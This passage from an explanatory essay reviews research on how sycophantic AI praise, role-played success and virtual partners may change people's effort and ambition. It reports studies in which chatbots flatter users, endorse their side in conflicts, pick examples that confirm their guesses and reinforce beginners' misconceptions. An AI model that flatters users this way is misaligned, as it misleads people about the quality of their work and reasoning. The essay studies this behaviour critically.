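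People can't learn much from such praise. Suppose half of Hanna's drafts are good, and the companion praises 90% of the good ones and 80% of the weak ones. Its praise then raises the chance that a draft is good from 50% to only 53%. Praise from a strict supervisor, who praises 60% of good drafts and 5% of weak ones, would raise it to 92%. If Hanna takes the companion's praise as seriously as she would take the supervisor's, she will badly overestimate her draft. If she allows for how freely the companion gives praise, it should barely change her opinion of the draft, although she may still enjoy it.

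It is unclear how much people allow for this. Vennemeyer and colleagues cite research in which users generally did not suspect that praise from AI had an ulterior motive. They also cite a review of the psychology of praise, which concludes that praise helps only when people see it as sincere and deserved.

### Praise for ability, effort and results

The best-known experiments on praise compare different kinds of it. In *Praise for Intelligence Can Undermine Children's Motivation and Performance* (1998), Claudia Mueller and Carol Dweck gave American fifth-graders a test of abstract reasoning, then praised some for their intelligence and others for their effort. According to Parenting Science's *Praise and intelligence*, the children praised for intelligence tended to prefer easy tasks afterwards, and those praised for effort preferred challenging ones. One explanation is that a child who believes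 she succeeded because she is clever may avoid hard tasks because failing would suggest that she isn't.

Later results are mixed. *Effects of Praise and “Easy” Feedback on Children’s Persistence and Self-Evaluations*, by Bennett-Pierre, Chernuta and colleagues, cites several experiments that found a similar pattern in younger children, and one by Li and Bates (2019) that did not find it in 9- to 13-year-olds in China. In the paper's own experiment, 150 American children aged 7 and 8 solved two easy puzzles over a video call, fitting shapes together to fill an outline. After each puzzle, some children heard "You must be good at puzzles" and others heard "You must have worked hard on that puzzle". Two more groups heard that the puzzle must have been easy, and a comparison group heard only that they had finished. The children then had two minutes to try a much harder puzzle, which they failed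 to complete. Afterward they answered questions, including whether they wanted to try it again.

Praise for ability and praise for effort led to about the same persistence, but with 30 children in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a large difference (*d* = 0.8). In a comparison that the researchers had not planned as a main test, children praised for effort were more persistent than those who heard no praise (*d* = 0.61), though the true effect could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.1. Teachers College, Columbia University's *Not all praise is equal* describes an experiment by De Meester and colleagues (2022) in which 176 children succeeded at easy movement tasks and then failed at harder ones. Children praised for their effort and perseverance chose more challenging tasks than those given neutral positive feedback. There is some evidence that praising effort helps children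 persist, but it is less certain that praising their ability does harm.

Most people who use AI are older than these children, and may react differently. Bennett-Pierre and colleagues cite a study in which college students reported more intrinsic motivation after praise for effort than after praise for ability, but were no more likely to do things like take extra puzzles home. They also cite evidence that praise for effort can backfire with adolescents, who may conclude that the adult thinks their ability is low.

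These results are also hard to apply to AI because models mostly praise the outcome, while the experiments mostly compared praise for ability with praise for effort. If Hanna reads that her paragraphs are exceptional, she might credit her talent or her hard work, or just conclude that the paragraphs need no more attention. The idea that people work to close the gap between a goal and their perceived progress is more relevant here, and it implies that she will stop revising. Replies can also mix kinds of praise. *Good job, you're so smart* (2010) tested such mixtures on 135 kindergarteners, and according to Bennett-Pierre and colleagues, children persisted more when a larger share of the praise was for effort.

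### Inflated praise and self-esteem

The strength of praise may matter as much as what it is for. Eddie Brummelman and colleagues (2014) tested this in *"That's Not Just Beautiful—That's Incredibly Beautiful!"*. Children copied a painting. Some then received a note, supposedly from a professional painter, calling their drawing beautiful or *incredibly* beautiful, while others got no praise. The children then chose which pictures to copy next, knowing that the difficult ones would teach them more than the easy ones.

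After inflated praise, children with low self-esteem chose fewer difficult pictures, while children with high self-esteem chose more. Brummelman and colleagues suggest that extreme praise sets a standard, and that children who doubt themselves avoid hard tasks because they fear falling short of it. They also found that adults gave more inflated praise to children with low self-esteem, presumably to help them. An AI model trained on what people like to hear might also give more inflated praise to users who seem unsure of themselves.

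This experiment is one of the most relevant to AI praise and ambition because it varied how excessive the praise was and then recorded which tasks the children chose. But the children had reason to care what a professional painter would think of their next drawing. Hanna has less reason to fear disappointing a program that will probably call her next draft exceptional too. She may be more afraid of sending the application to people who are harder to please.

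### When praise raises motivation

Praise often increases motivation. In *Psychological Bulletin*, Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) published a meta-analysis of 128 experiments on rewards and intrinsic motivation. In a typical experiment, people worked on an interesting puzzle, with or without a reward, and researchers then recorded how long they carried on by choice. Rewards such as money tended to reduce this time if people had expected to get them for doing the task. Praise and other positive feedback increased both this time (*d* = 0.33) and how interesting people said the task was (*d* = 0.31). The increase in time was larger among college students than among children.

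The usual explanation is that praise makes people feel competent, which they enjoy, whereas a payment can make them feel controlled. But praise can lose its benefit when people feel it is meant to manipulate them.

These results are evidence against the idea that praise must be deserved to motivate people. When researchers assign praise at random, it doesn't depend on how well people did. If it still makes people continue with a puzzle, praise can raise motivation without being earned, at least when people believe it. But people in these experiments usually heard praise a few times in one session, from someone who had no obvious habit of praising everybody, so the results are weak evidence of what happens after a hundred compliments from the same source. The experiments also tested whether people continue with an enjoyable task, and much of the work Hanna would like to avoid is not enjoyable.

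### Rewards that do not depend on effort

In *Learned Industriousness* (1992), the psychologist Robert Eisenberger argued that people learn how much to dislike effort. He proposed that when hard work regularly leads to a reward, people associate the feeling of effort with the reward and find it less unpleasant, which should make them more willing to work hard at other things too. In experiments by Eisenberger and colleagues, people rewarded for difficult tasks later put more effort into a different task than people given the same rewards for easy ones.

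A reward that people get whether or not they try would not teach them that effort brings rewards, and could teach them that little effort is enough. Suppose Hanna spends ten minutes on a draft and gets praise that she values at 9, then spends three hours on the next and gets praise that she values at 10. Almost three hours of extra work have brought her only 1 more. In the cost-benefit theories of effort, people work harder only as long as the extra effort brings enough extra reward, so praise that hardly varies gives her little reason to do more than the minimum. In Eisenberger's theory, the effect could also last and spread from writing to other kinds of work.

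AI praise is a greater danger to effort when it replaces other rewards than when it adds to them. If Hanna still cares mainly about getting the research post, she still has a reason to work, and the companion's praise is a small extra. Someone who writes stories only to show them to a companion is at greater risk, because praise may be the only reward the stories bring.

When rewards stop, animals and people usually give up sooner if every attempt used to bring a reward than if only some did. Psychologists call this the *partial reinforcement extinction effect*. One explanation is that the change is obvious to someone used to constant success, but hard to tell from an ordinary run of bad luck for someone used to occasional success.

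If 95% of attempts normally succeed, the chance of two failures in a row is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, so two failures are strong evidence that something has changed. If 30% of attempts succeed, 17 failures in a row would be about as surprising (0.7^17 ≈ 0.23%). The first two rejections might therefore discourage someone whose writing has always been praised, while someone used to a mixed reception might send out many more applications before giving up.

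This argument assumes that people expect from others what they get from AI. Hanna knows that a selection committee is not a chatbot, and if she expects different things from each, she may learn nothing from a rejection about how well her work is going. The effect also concerns what people do after rewards stop, and a companion's praise can continue, so the effect would matter mainly when people take their work elsewhere. Researchers have not tested whether past AI praise makes people quit sooner when they do.

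### More confidence without more progress

Several experiments have measured how sycophantic AI changes what people believe. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that such AI can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly but doesn't know the AI is choosing evidence to suit them.

Suppose someone is trying to discover the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. She thinks the rule is "even numbers that go up by two", but it is really "any even numbers", and at first she considers the two equally likely. Suppose a fifth of the even-number sequences she might see go up by two. A sycophantic AI shows her 8-10-12, which fits both rules but is five times as likely to appear if her rule is right. She should now be 83% sure of her rule (5/6), and 96% sure after a second such example (25/26). Her confidence has nearly doubled, but she has learned nothing,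 because the AI chose its examples to match her guess. An AI that picked even-number sequences at random would have had a 96% chance of disproving her rule within two examples.

In their experiment, 557 Americans and others recruited online tried to discover this rule in three rounds with GPT-5.1. Everyone began with 2-4-6, and the AI supplied the next two sequences. In each round, people stated their best guess and how likely they thought it was to be right. The table shows how many had found the rule by the end.

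| What the AI did | Found the rule |
|---|---|
| Showed random even-number sequences | 29.5% |
| Showed sequences that contradicted the person's guess | 14.1% |
| Praised and validated the person's thinking | 11.8% |
| Showed sequences that fitted the person's guess | 8.4% |
| Had no special instructions | 5.9% |

People who used the ordinary chatbot found the rule a fifth as often as people who saw random sequences, and the chatbot inflated their confidence about as much as the deliberately sycophantic versions did. More people in the random group dropped out, but the gap in how often the groups found the rule is too large for dropout to explain.

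The chatbot instructed to make people feel intelligent did no worse than the ordinary one, so flattering language was probably not the main problem. The choice of examples seems to have mattered more. The result suggests that people may stop looking for a better answer because they feel sure of the one they have. The experiment could not show this directly, because everyone did exactly three rounds. If Batista and Griffiths had let people ask for as many sequences as they wanted, they could have seen whether the more confident ones stopped sooner.

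### Feeling above average and in the right

Sycophantic AI can also change what people think of themselves. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments with 3,285 people in total. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) says that people in the first experiment talked briefly about gun control with one of three chatbots, which either validated their views, questioned them or had no special instructions. A comparison group talked to a chatbot about cats and dogs. The later experiments added other political topics and newer models.

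After talking to a sycophantic chatbot, people had more extreme views and were more certain of them. They were also more likely to consider themselves better than average in qualities such as intelligence and empathy, even though the conversations were about politics and gave them no new evidence of either. The third experiment separated the effects of validation and one-sided facts. The facts were the main reason people's views changed, and the validation was the main reason they enjoyed the conversation.

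A higher opinion of one's intelligence could either raise or lower effort, and researchers disagree about self-efficacy in the same way. Rathje and colleagues measured what people thought of themselves but not what they attempted afterward. The conversations were brief, and the boost may have worn off by the next day.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, came closer to measuring effort by asking people whether they would do something difficult. They first found that 11 AI models endorsed people's actions 49% more often than humans did. They then tested how such endorsement affected people in a conflict, in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own life with an AI over eight turns. The AI either took their side or disapproved of what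 they had done.

People whose side the AI had taken rated themselves about 25% more in the right. They were also about 10% less willing to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their own behaviour, a difference of half a point on a seven-point scale. When people read about an imaginary conflict instead, they were 21% to 28% less willing. People also wrote letters to the other person, and 75% of the letters from those who had used the disapproving AI contained an apology or admitted fault, compared with 50% from those who had used the sycophantic one.

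People are unlikely to make the effort to repair a friendship if they believe they have done nothing wrong. They might also make less effort to improve a weak essay if an AI endorses it. But apart from the letters, Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do, not whether they actually made up. They also had no neutral comparison, so some of the difference may be due to the critical AI pushing people to apologise rather than the sycophantic AI discouraging them. Whether the AI's style was warm or machine-like made no detectable difference to these results, which again suggests that what an AI endorses matters more than how kindly it does so.

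AI advice that endorses people's leanings can still move them away from those leanings. Conlon and Schwardmann, whose abstract appears on Human Progress, gave 1,500 people AI advice on 30 kinds of decisions. The AI flattered them and favoured their initial leanings, but on average the advice moved their choices away from those leanings, contrary to what most experts had predicted. Although the advice was biased overall, it may have included considerations that people had not thought of. Similarly, an AI that calls Hanna's draft exceptional and then lists four possible improvements could leave her with more to do than before.

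### Direct tests of AI praise and effort

No published experiment seems to vary only how much an AI praises people and then measure whether they persist or choose harder tasks. The closest is Naveed and Fain's writing experiment, in which 198 people wrote two emails, one complaining about a wrong delivery and the other about noisy neighbours. They wrote each draft alone, got feedback from an AI at least twice, and then submitted a final version. The AI was not allowed to write the email. It was randomly assigned to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, or to have no special instructions about its manner.

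| AI's manner | Average words added | Average gain in quality (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 14.7 | 0.34 |
| No special instructions | 8.9 | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 6.7 | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.8 | 0.24 |

People added about eight more words to their emails after objective feedback than after mildly sycophantic feedback (95% interval 3 to 14). This fits the idea that people do less to improve their work when they hear that it is already good. However, strong sycophancy did not reduce revision more than mild sycophancy, and neither the amount of text people changed nor the quality of the final emails differed significantly. Extra words are also a poor measure of effort, since someone can work hard at making an email shorter.

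Even if the objective AI did make people work harder, less praise may not be the reason, because the AI also pointed out problems more readily, which gave people more to fix. To separate these effects, an experiment would need to give everyone the same criticisms and vary only the compliments.

The experiment also couldn't show whether frank feedback puts people off, because participants had to ask for it twice to finish the task. If people go elsewhere to avoid honest criticism, it can't improve their work. In a separate experiment by Naveed and Fain, in which 200 people discussed their opinions, the objective AI got lower ratings for respect (3.7 out of 5, against 4.5 for the strongly sycophantic one) and left people less satisfied. Outside an experiment, some of them might have stopped using it. Cheng and colleagues found that people were 13% more willing to return to a sycophantic AI.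 *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), which includes a three-week study, also reports that most people preferred a sycophantic AI after trying alternatives.

Sycophancy can also lead people to leave more of the thinking to AI. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), beginners used an assistant to fix faulty machine learning programs. A highly sycophantic assistant reinforced their misconceptions, and they relied on it too much and did worse. Most of them did not notice that it was sycophantic.

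Better evidence may come from a planned trial listed in the AEA RCT Registry. It is designed to offer people a choice between basic questions and ones that are harder or take longer, and to record how much extra pay they want for the more demanding ones, which is a good measure of willingness to make an effort. However, the trial varies whether people have had access to an AI adviser, not how much the adviser praises them.

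### Encouragement for people who doubt themselves

Some people give up because they underestimate what they can do, and a kind word might be enough to get them to try. Some evidence suggests that AI can provide this encouragement, but most of it is self-reported. In *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought* (2026), people tried an AI writing coach that praised particular achievements, such as a sentence that summed up a paragraph well. It gave slightly more suggestions than compliments. People rated its balance of praise and criticism more highly than any other aspect of its feedback, and in interviews they consistently liked its encouraging tone. The study did not test whether they wrote more or revised harder as a result.

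*AI Twin* (2026) describes a different form of encouragement, which showed learners a goal more than it praised them. People learning English heard an AI copy of their own voice restate what they had said in more fluent English. Of 20 learners, 13 found this the most motivating way to practise. Some felt more able to improve, and others liked hearing the speaker they hoped to become, but a few were uncomfortable with the difference between the copy and themselves. The learners judged their own motivation, and did so after a short trial of something new.

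Shao and Wang found larger gains in self-efficacy among students with lower grades, which may mean that people who doubt themselves benefit most. But the chatbot also helped those students write, so encouragement may not have caused the gains.

Researchers at MIT are testing whether the right amount of flattery depends on the person. According to LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy*, they vary flattering language separately from answers that distort the facts to fit what the user believes. They suggest that a new employee with little confidence might benefit from more reassurance, while an experienced manager might want none. They have not yet reported results, and they are measuring how people use advice and how good their decisions are, but not how hard people work.

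In Brummelman's experiment, the children with low self-esteem were the ones who avoided challenges after hearing that their drawings were incredible, which is a reason not to simply give the least confident people the most praise. But an assistant can reassure someone without exaggerating. It could tell Hanna that her second paragraph clearly explains her interest in public health, that the first does not yet mention any experience, and that she has time to fix it before the deadline. That would give her a reason to think she can succeed and something to do next.

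## Simulated success and the goals people set

A companion that points out gaps in Hanna's application helps her towards a real research post, but it can also let her pretend she already has one, as it did in the role-played interview. Other people describe a novel to a companion and are told how moving it is before they have written a page, or play a surgeon in a story that runs for months. Someone with a virtual partner can act out a first date, a quarrel and a proposal without ever asking anyone out. These experiences could make the real goals seem less urgent, but could also give people the confidence or skill to pursue them.

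### Enjoying success and practising for it

In *imagined attainment*, people enjoy a goal as if they had already reached it, while in *rehearsal* they practise the hard steps that lead to it. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the person could have done badly. If the pretend interviewer asks Hanna how she would handle missing answers in a health survey, and she has to work out a reply, she is rehearsing. If the interviewer is charmed by whatever she types, she is only imagining that she got the job.

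Many role-plays mix the two, for example, with twenty minutes of difficult questions followed by a celebration. Companions may lean towards the celebration because developers train models partly on what users like, and few users would rate a rejection highly.

### How a pretend success could satisfy a real goal

Hanna wants the research post partly for the pay and training, and partly for the pride and respect it would bring. The role-play gives her some of that pride and respect now, so she has less to gain from the real post, while applying takes as much work as before. She may also feel closer to getting the post than she is, which should reduce her effort if people work to close the gap between where they think they are and their goal.

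Suppose she values the post at 10, including 4 for pride and respect. She thinks she has a 35% chance of getting it and rates the effort of applying at 3. Applying is worth 3.5 − 3 = 0.5, so she applies. If the role-play has already given her half of the pride and respect, the post is worth only 8, and applying is worth 2.8 − 3 = −0.2, so she doesn't apply. With a 60% chance of success, she would apply in either case, so a pretend success should matter most to people who were already undecided.

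It should also matter most for goals people pursue for the feelings they bring. Hanna can't pay rent with a pretend salary, but someone who wants to write a novel mainly to be admired might find a companion's admiration a fair substitute.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that people can be satisfied by success they know is pretend. It could instead make them want more. The role-play may be the first time Hanna has pictured herself as a researcher, and she may like the idea enough to apply.

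### Positive fantasies and energy

In a 2002 study, the psychologist Gabriele Oettingen and her colleague Doris Mayer asked college students to write down their thoughts about someone they had a crush on. Students with more positive fantasies were less likely to have started a relationship with that person five months later. The researchers found similar patterns among people looking for work and recovering from hip surgery. Low effort, such as sending few job applications, seemed to explain part of the link. But these were correlations, and people may daydream more when their prospects are poor.

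Kappes and Oettingen (2011), in *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy*, therefore assigned fantasies at random in four experiments with American students. In the first, 164 women imagined wearing beautiful high-heeled shoes. Half then imagined how much everyone admired them, and half questioned whether the shoes were really so wonderful. Systolic blood pressure, which tends to rise when people prepare for something demanding, fell by 1.7 points in the first group and rose by 0.2 in the second. This difference is small compared with the range of individual changes, from a fall of 29 points to a rise of 21.

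In the second experiment, 50 students expected to write an essay for a $200 prize. Those who first imagined winning rated their energy at 2.18 out of 5, compared with 2.75 for those who imagined that things would not go well. The gap might have arisen because imagining problems raised energy, so the third experiment used a neutral comparison. Some students imagined a perfect week, while others wrote whatever they thought about the coming week. Those who imagined a perfect week again felt less energetic (2.27 against 3.00), and a week later they reported having managed the week less well.

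The result a week later is weak evidence. Only 40 of the 49 students returned, and more were missing from the group that had imagined a perfect week. One of the questions was also whether the week had gone better or worse than they had imagined. Students who had imagined a perfect week were likely to be disappointed, even if they had worked as hard as the others.

The fourth experiment tested whether fantasies relax people by satisfying a need. Kappes and Oettingen gave 80 students salty crackers and let half of them drink afterwards. Some then imagined getting an A in an exam, and others imagined drinking a glass of iced water.

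| Students | Change in blood pressure after imagining an A | After imagining a drink |
|---|---|---|
| No longer thirsty | −7.1 | −1.6 |
| Still thirsty | 0.0 | −4.5 |

Fantasizing seemed to relax students when it was about what they wanted most at that moment. This fits the idea that a fantasy can satisfy a goal early, and it suggests that people with strong ambitions could be the most affected. But the researchers did not measure how hard the students then worked. Even the students who expected to write an essay only rated how energetic they felt.

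Kappes and Oettingen acknowledge that relaxation can be useful and that positive fantasies might help with easy tasks. A happy fantasy could help Hanna if she is too nervous to send her finished application, but it is more likely to hurt if she still has three pages to write.

In a later review, *From Feeling Good to Doing Good*, Oettingen and Gollwitzer (2019) concluded that positive fantasies make people feel happy and accomplished but lead to low effort and little success. Much of the research they rely on is their own, so large replications by other researchers would be more convincing than another review.

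A role-play with AI could have a stronger effect than these fantasies because it can last for hours and the congratulations seem to come from someone else. It could also have a weaker effect, because the AI can raise obstacles that a daydreamer would leave out. Researchers could test this by having some job seekers role-play an interview that ends in an offer and others role-play one with difficult questions, then counting how many applications each group sends in the following month.

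### Announcing a goal

People can also feel they have made progress because someone else knows their plans. According to *self-completion theory*, people committed to an identity, such as lawyer or scientist, look for signs that they already have it. Passing an exam is one such sign, and so is having others notice their plans.

In *When Intentions Go Public*, Gollwitzer, Sheeran and colleagues (2009) tested this with German students. In one experiment, psychology students wrote down two plans for studying in the coming week. The experimenter either read the plans or said that the page had been included by mistake and would be thrown away. In two other experiments, students said they intended to use opportunities to learn about law or therapy, and the experimenter either noticed this answer or did not. The students then had a chance to act on their intentions.

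| What the students did | Intention noticed | Intention not noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology students: days on which they acted on each plan | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Law students: minutes spent on practice cases | 41.5 | 45.7 |
| Aspiring clinical psychologists: minutes spent watching a therapy session | 29.5 | 34.2 |

Psychology students who did not want to become clinicians showed no detectable difference when the experimenter noticed their intention. In another experiment, with 24 law students, those who had told others their plans already felt more like lawyers than those who had not.

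The results consistently point in the direction the theory predicts, which gives it some support, but the experiments were small. The students reported the number of days themselves. The result for aspiring clinicians was statistically significant only because the researchers tested for a difference only in the direction they expected (*p* = 0.04; the usual test would give 0.08). Among the 13 most committed of these students, the difference was 11 minutes (*d* = 2.96), and an effect that large in so few people is almost certainly an overestimate.

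If Hanna tells her AI companion that she is going to be an epidemiologist and it replies that she already thinks like one, she may feel less need to prove it. But the theory is about being noticed by other people, and she might not care about a program's response.

### Telling an AI coach

Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026), in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, found that people who told an AI their goals made more progress. They had British and American workers set three career goals for the next month. Some first talked with an AI career coach called Leon, for 22 minutes on average. Others first answered written questions on similar topics, and a comparison group just typed in their goals.

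Two weeks later, the people who had talked to Leon rated their progress at 3.45 out of 7, and the comparison group rated theirs at 3.02 (*d* = 0.33). The group with written questions rated theirs at 3.34, which did not differ significantly from either of the other groups. Most of the benefit may therefore come from thinking carefully about goals, which people can do on paper.

Leon did make people feel more accountable than answering written questions (*d* = 0.43) or receiving no support (*d* = 0.68). This feeling helped to explain progress when the researchers compared Leon with the written questions, but not when they compared Leon with no support. People who feel accountable may also exaggerate their progress, and nobody checked the progress they reported. The results cover only 323 of the 517 people who entered the trial, because many failed attention checks or did not return.

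This result is compatible with the experiments on announced intentions, because the experimenter in those studies noticed the students' plans and moved on, whereas Leon asked follow-up questions and invited people to report back. Leon also helped people set more specific goals, which scored 2.04 out of 4, compared with 0.75 in the group without support. Gollwitzer and colleagues had wondered whether specific plans and more accountability would prevent the harm. A companion that asks on Friday whether Hanna wrote the second page is therefore more likely to help than one that admires her plan and changes the subject.

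### Rehearsal with simulated people

Rehearsal can improve skills as well as confidence. Medical schools have long used actors to play patients, and meta-analyses have found that this improves students' communication and confidence. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025) had 94 novice counsellors hold three text conversations with AI patients in a 75-minute session. During the second, half of the counsellors received AI feedback on their replies, with examples of better ones.

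The counsellors who received feedback got better at asking questions and at reflecting patients' feelings back to them. The share of messages that showed strong empathy fell by 9.6 percentage points among counsellors who only practised and rose by 5.4 points among those who received feedback, although that rise could have been chance. The difference between the groups was fairly large (*d* = 0.72).

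Practice alone nevertheless raised people's confidence in their ability to explore a patient's problem by about a third of a point on an eight-point scale. They had underestimated this ability relative to others before practising, and slightly overestimated it afterwards. Even a realistic, demanding role-play can therefore increase self-efficacy without a matching increase in skill.

Louie and colleagues suggest that the counsellors learned from how the simulated patients responded. The patients were sceptical of advice, and both groups gave less inappropriate advice by the end. But the patients responded similarly to empathetic and unempathetic replies, so counsellors with no other feedback had little reason to be empathetic. In the same way, Hanna won't find out which of her interview answers are weak from an interviewer who likes them all.

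The final test was another conversation with an AI patient in the same session. The study does not show whether people became better at counselling real patients or more likely to volunteer for it.

Picturing success can be part of a useful rehearsal. In *mental contrasting*, people imagine a future they want and then the obstacles in the way. Oettingen, Mayer and Sevincer (2009) reported that this gave people who expected to succeed the energy to commit to a goal. One test involved giving a talk on camera. Expecting to succeed matters because someone who thinks about the obstacles and doubts she can overcome them may sensibly give up.

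### Video games and young men's working hours

Video games have offered simulated success for decades, so they might show whether people work less when simulated success becomes easier to find. In *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men*, Aguiar, Bils and colleagues (2017) studied why American men in their twenties had reduced their working hours more than older men since 2004. The younger men had also moved much of their free time to gaming and other recreational computer use.

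These men might have been gaming more only because they had less work. To test whether games had also become more attractive, the economists used time diaries to estimate how much each leisure activity normally grows when people have more free time. As an invented example, suppose 10% more free time normally leads to 20% more gaming. If free time rises by 10% and gaming rises by 50%, the extra growth suggests that games have become more attractive. The economists then estimated how much this would draw people away from work.

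Aguiar and colleagues concluded that better games and recreational computing explained about half of the increase in young men's leisure, and would have reduced their working hours by 1.5% to 3%, or 36 to 72 minutes in a 40-hour week. That reduction would account for 38% to 79% of the difference between the declines in younger and older men's working hours. In the version of the paper published in 2020, they again argued that better leisure technology had made young men's free time more valuable to them.

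These estimates depend on the economists' model because nobody assigned games at random. They also don't separate the effect of simulated success from the other reasons people play, such as having fun and spending time with friends. Better television could also draw people away from work without making them feel successful. A man who plays for an extra hour may want a promotion as much as before but value his evenings more.

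An AI companion could take time away from work in the same way if people spend many hours with it. Ten minutes of pretend interviews would take little time from Hanna's application, so they could reduce her effort only by changing how she feels about applying.

### Virtual partners and the wish for a real one

Virtual partners are a closer test because they offer some of what people want from a real relationship. *Are AI lovers replacing real romantic partners?* (Dolan, 2025) describes a survey by Zhao and colleagues of 503 people in China who had been in a romantic relationship with a virtual character in the past year. The researchers recruited them through players of romance games such as *Light and Night*.

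People who felt closer to their virtual partner, or found the relationship more authentic, were less interested in marrying a real person. This was especially true of men. But people who felt happy and competent with their virtual partner had more positive attitudes to marriage and felt better able to achieve it. Those who were more immersed in the relationship were more likely to endorse traditional expectations about marriage, although the researchers had predicted the opposite.

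These results fit both the idea that virtual partners satisfy a need and the idea that they build confidence. But participants were surveyed only once, so people who already had little interest in marriage may have formed closer virtual relationships. Characters in such games largely follow written stories, while a chatbot can respond to anything a person reveals, which might make it a better substitute for a partner or place to practise.

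In *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen (2026) studied 16 young adults with AI partners through diaries and interviews. Participants said the relationships had improved their wellbeing and taught them social skills, but also that they had become less interested in romance with people. They expected more of future partners and felt confident enough to wait for someone who would treat them well.

These young adults had become more ambitious in one sense, because they wanted a better relationship than before. But ambition also requires an intention to pursue the goal, and that intention seemed to have weakened. Waiting for a kind partner is sensible for someone who used to accept bad treatment, but someone who compares every date with an AI companion that is always patient and available could end up waiting indefinitely. The study had 16 participants and no comparison group, so it cannot show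 how common either outcome is.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports an experiment in which AI designed to seek a relationship raised people's intention to look for AI companionship in future by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. But people who want more AI companionship do not necessarily want less human companionship. To test whether one replaces the other, researchers would need to assign virtual partners at random and record whether people still arrange dates.

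### Different reasons for changing a goal

AI may lead people to aim lower because a substitute has satisfied them, or because AI's abilities make their own success seem harder to achieve or less valuable. It may also lead them to aim higher by making goals that were out of reach seem feasible.

All of these could affect Hanna's plans for a research career. If pretend success has satisfied her, she might want the career again once the role-plays become boring. If she thinks AI will soon do the research better than she can, deleting the companion will make no difference. And if an assistant helps her run an analysis she could not have done before, she may become more ambitious but need the assistant to follow through. Researchers cannot distinguish these effects by asking only whether her goals have changed.

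### When AI seems unbeatable

Mathematicians have recently had to consider what their work is worth when AI can do much of it. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, three graduate students at MIT, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in mathematics and published the results in October 2026. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reports that about 70% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months, and 9% said more likely. 77% said AI had made them less motivated to do mathematical research, and 10% said more motivated.

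A proof can be worth less to a mathematician if AI is likely to find it first. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 76.5% of respondents would be unhappy if AI solved a problem they had worked on. Some had stopped talking about unfinished work because colleagues might use AI to solve the problem first. Many of the respondents used AI themselves, but they could have lost motivation even if they had never used it.

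The respondents also had practical reasons to reconsider. About 76% expected AI to make it harder to get a job that could lead to tenure. Someone who leaves for that reason may love mathematics as much as before, and may be just as ambitious if she founds a company or retrains as a doctor.

These answers are stated career intentions, which don't measure ambition. The question also covered only the direction of change, so a fall in the chance of staying from 90% to 89% would count the same as a fall to 10%. A larger share, 81%, had considered changing their plans because of AI, but only 8% had decided to, and 56% were undecided. To learn more, researchers would need to record which problems these mathematicians choose, how long they work on them and where they go next.

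The survey probably overrepresents people who were worried. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) says the survey began as a small questionnaire to gather views for a letter to the department about the trouble AI was causing. It then spread to nearly 60 universities, and responding was voluntary. It is also unclear how much of the doubt is new without similar figures from earlier years, since young researchers have long worried about finding permanent jobs. But the survey came before AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, so respondents may feel more discouraged now.

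DeepTech also reports that about 17% of the respondents paid $200 a month for ChatGPT's most expensive version, although more than half of those who used AI for research disliked doing so. DeepTech attributes this mostly to fear of falling behind. People evidently sometimes keep competing even after they lose motivation.

Computing students seem worried too, but less ready to leave their field. In *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence* (2026), students rated their stress about AI and their careers at 4.54 out of 7. They mildly disagreed that they had considered leaving a field because of AI (3.21) and disagreed more strongly that it had put them off particular courses (2.61). The survey would have missed students who had already left.

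Pessimism might reduce effort even among those who stay. A student interviewed for *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026) said classmates who expect never to get a job use this to justify having AI do their work. If they really expect this, they are working less because they see less reward in it. It could also just be an excuse, and one student's account of classmates' motives isn't enough to tell which.

### Go players who kept competing

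AI surpassed the best human players of the board game Go nearly ten years before it began solving famous problems in mathematics. Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players, lost to the program AlphaGo in 2016. He retired in 2019, citing unbeatable AI as one of his reasons.

Players in general kept improving, however. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, used a strong Go program to judge more than 5.8 million moves made by professionals between 1950 and 2021. After AI had surpassed humans, professionals made better decisions and more often played moves that nobody had tried in that position before.

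This is evidence against the idea that people inevitably stop trying once AI is better than they are. But the researchers measured the quality of moves, and players can improve by memorising what a program recommends without working harder or aiming higher. The data also come only from people who kept playing, so anyone who gave up would be missing from the later years.

Professional Go players can still win titles and prize money however strong the programs become, because human tournaments exclude AI, but a mathematician who wants to be the first to prove a theorem has to compete with AI directly. People may therefore keep their ambitions more easily when the reward depends on beating other people, or on the experience itself, than when it depends on producing something before AI can.

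In *Mathematics of the Future* (2026), Etingof and Gerovitch, of MIT's mathematics department, argue that their profession should reward mathematicians less for proving a result first and more for understanding, judgement and explanation. AI could then give people more to explore instead of taking away their goals. But this is a proposal, and a young mathematician who needs a job next year still depends on what hiring committees value now.

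### When more seems possible

An assistant may lead people to start projects they would otherwise have left alone. Anthropic, the company that makes the assistant Claude, surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers for *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025). They estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done without it. This included exploratory work and tools that were useful but not worth building by hand.

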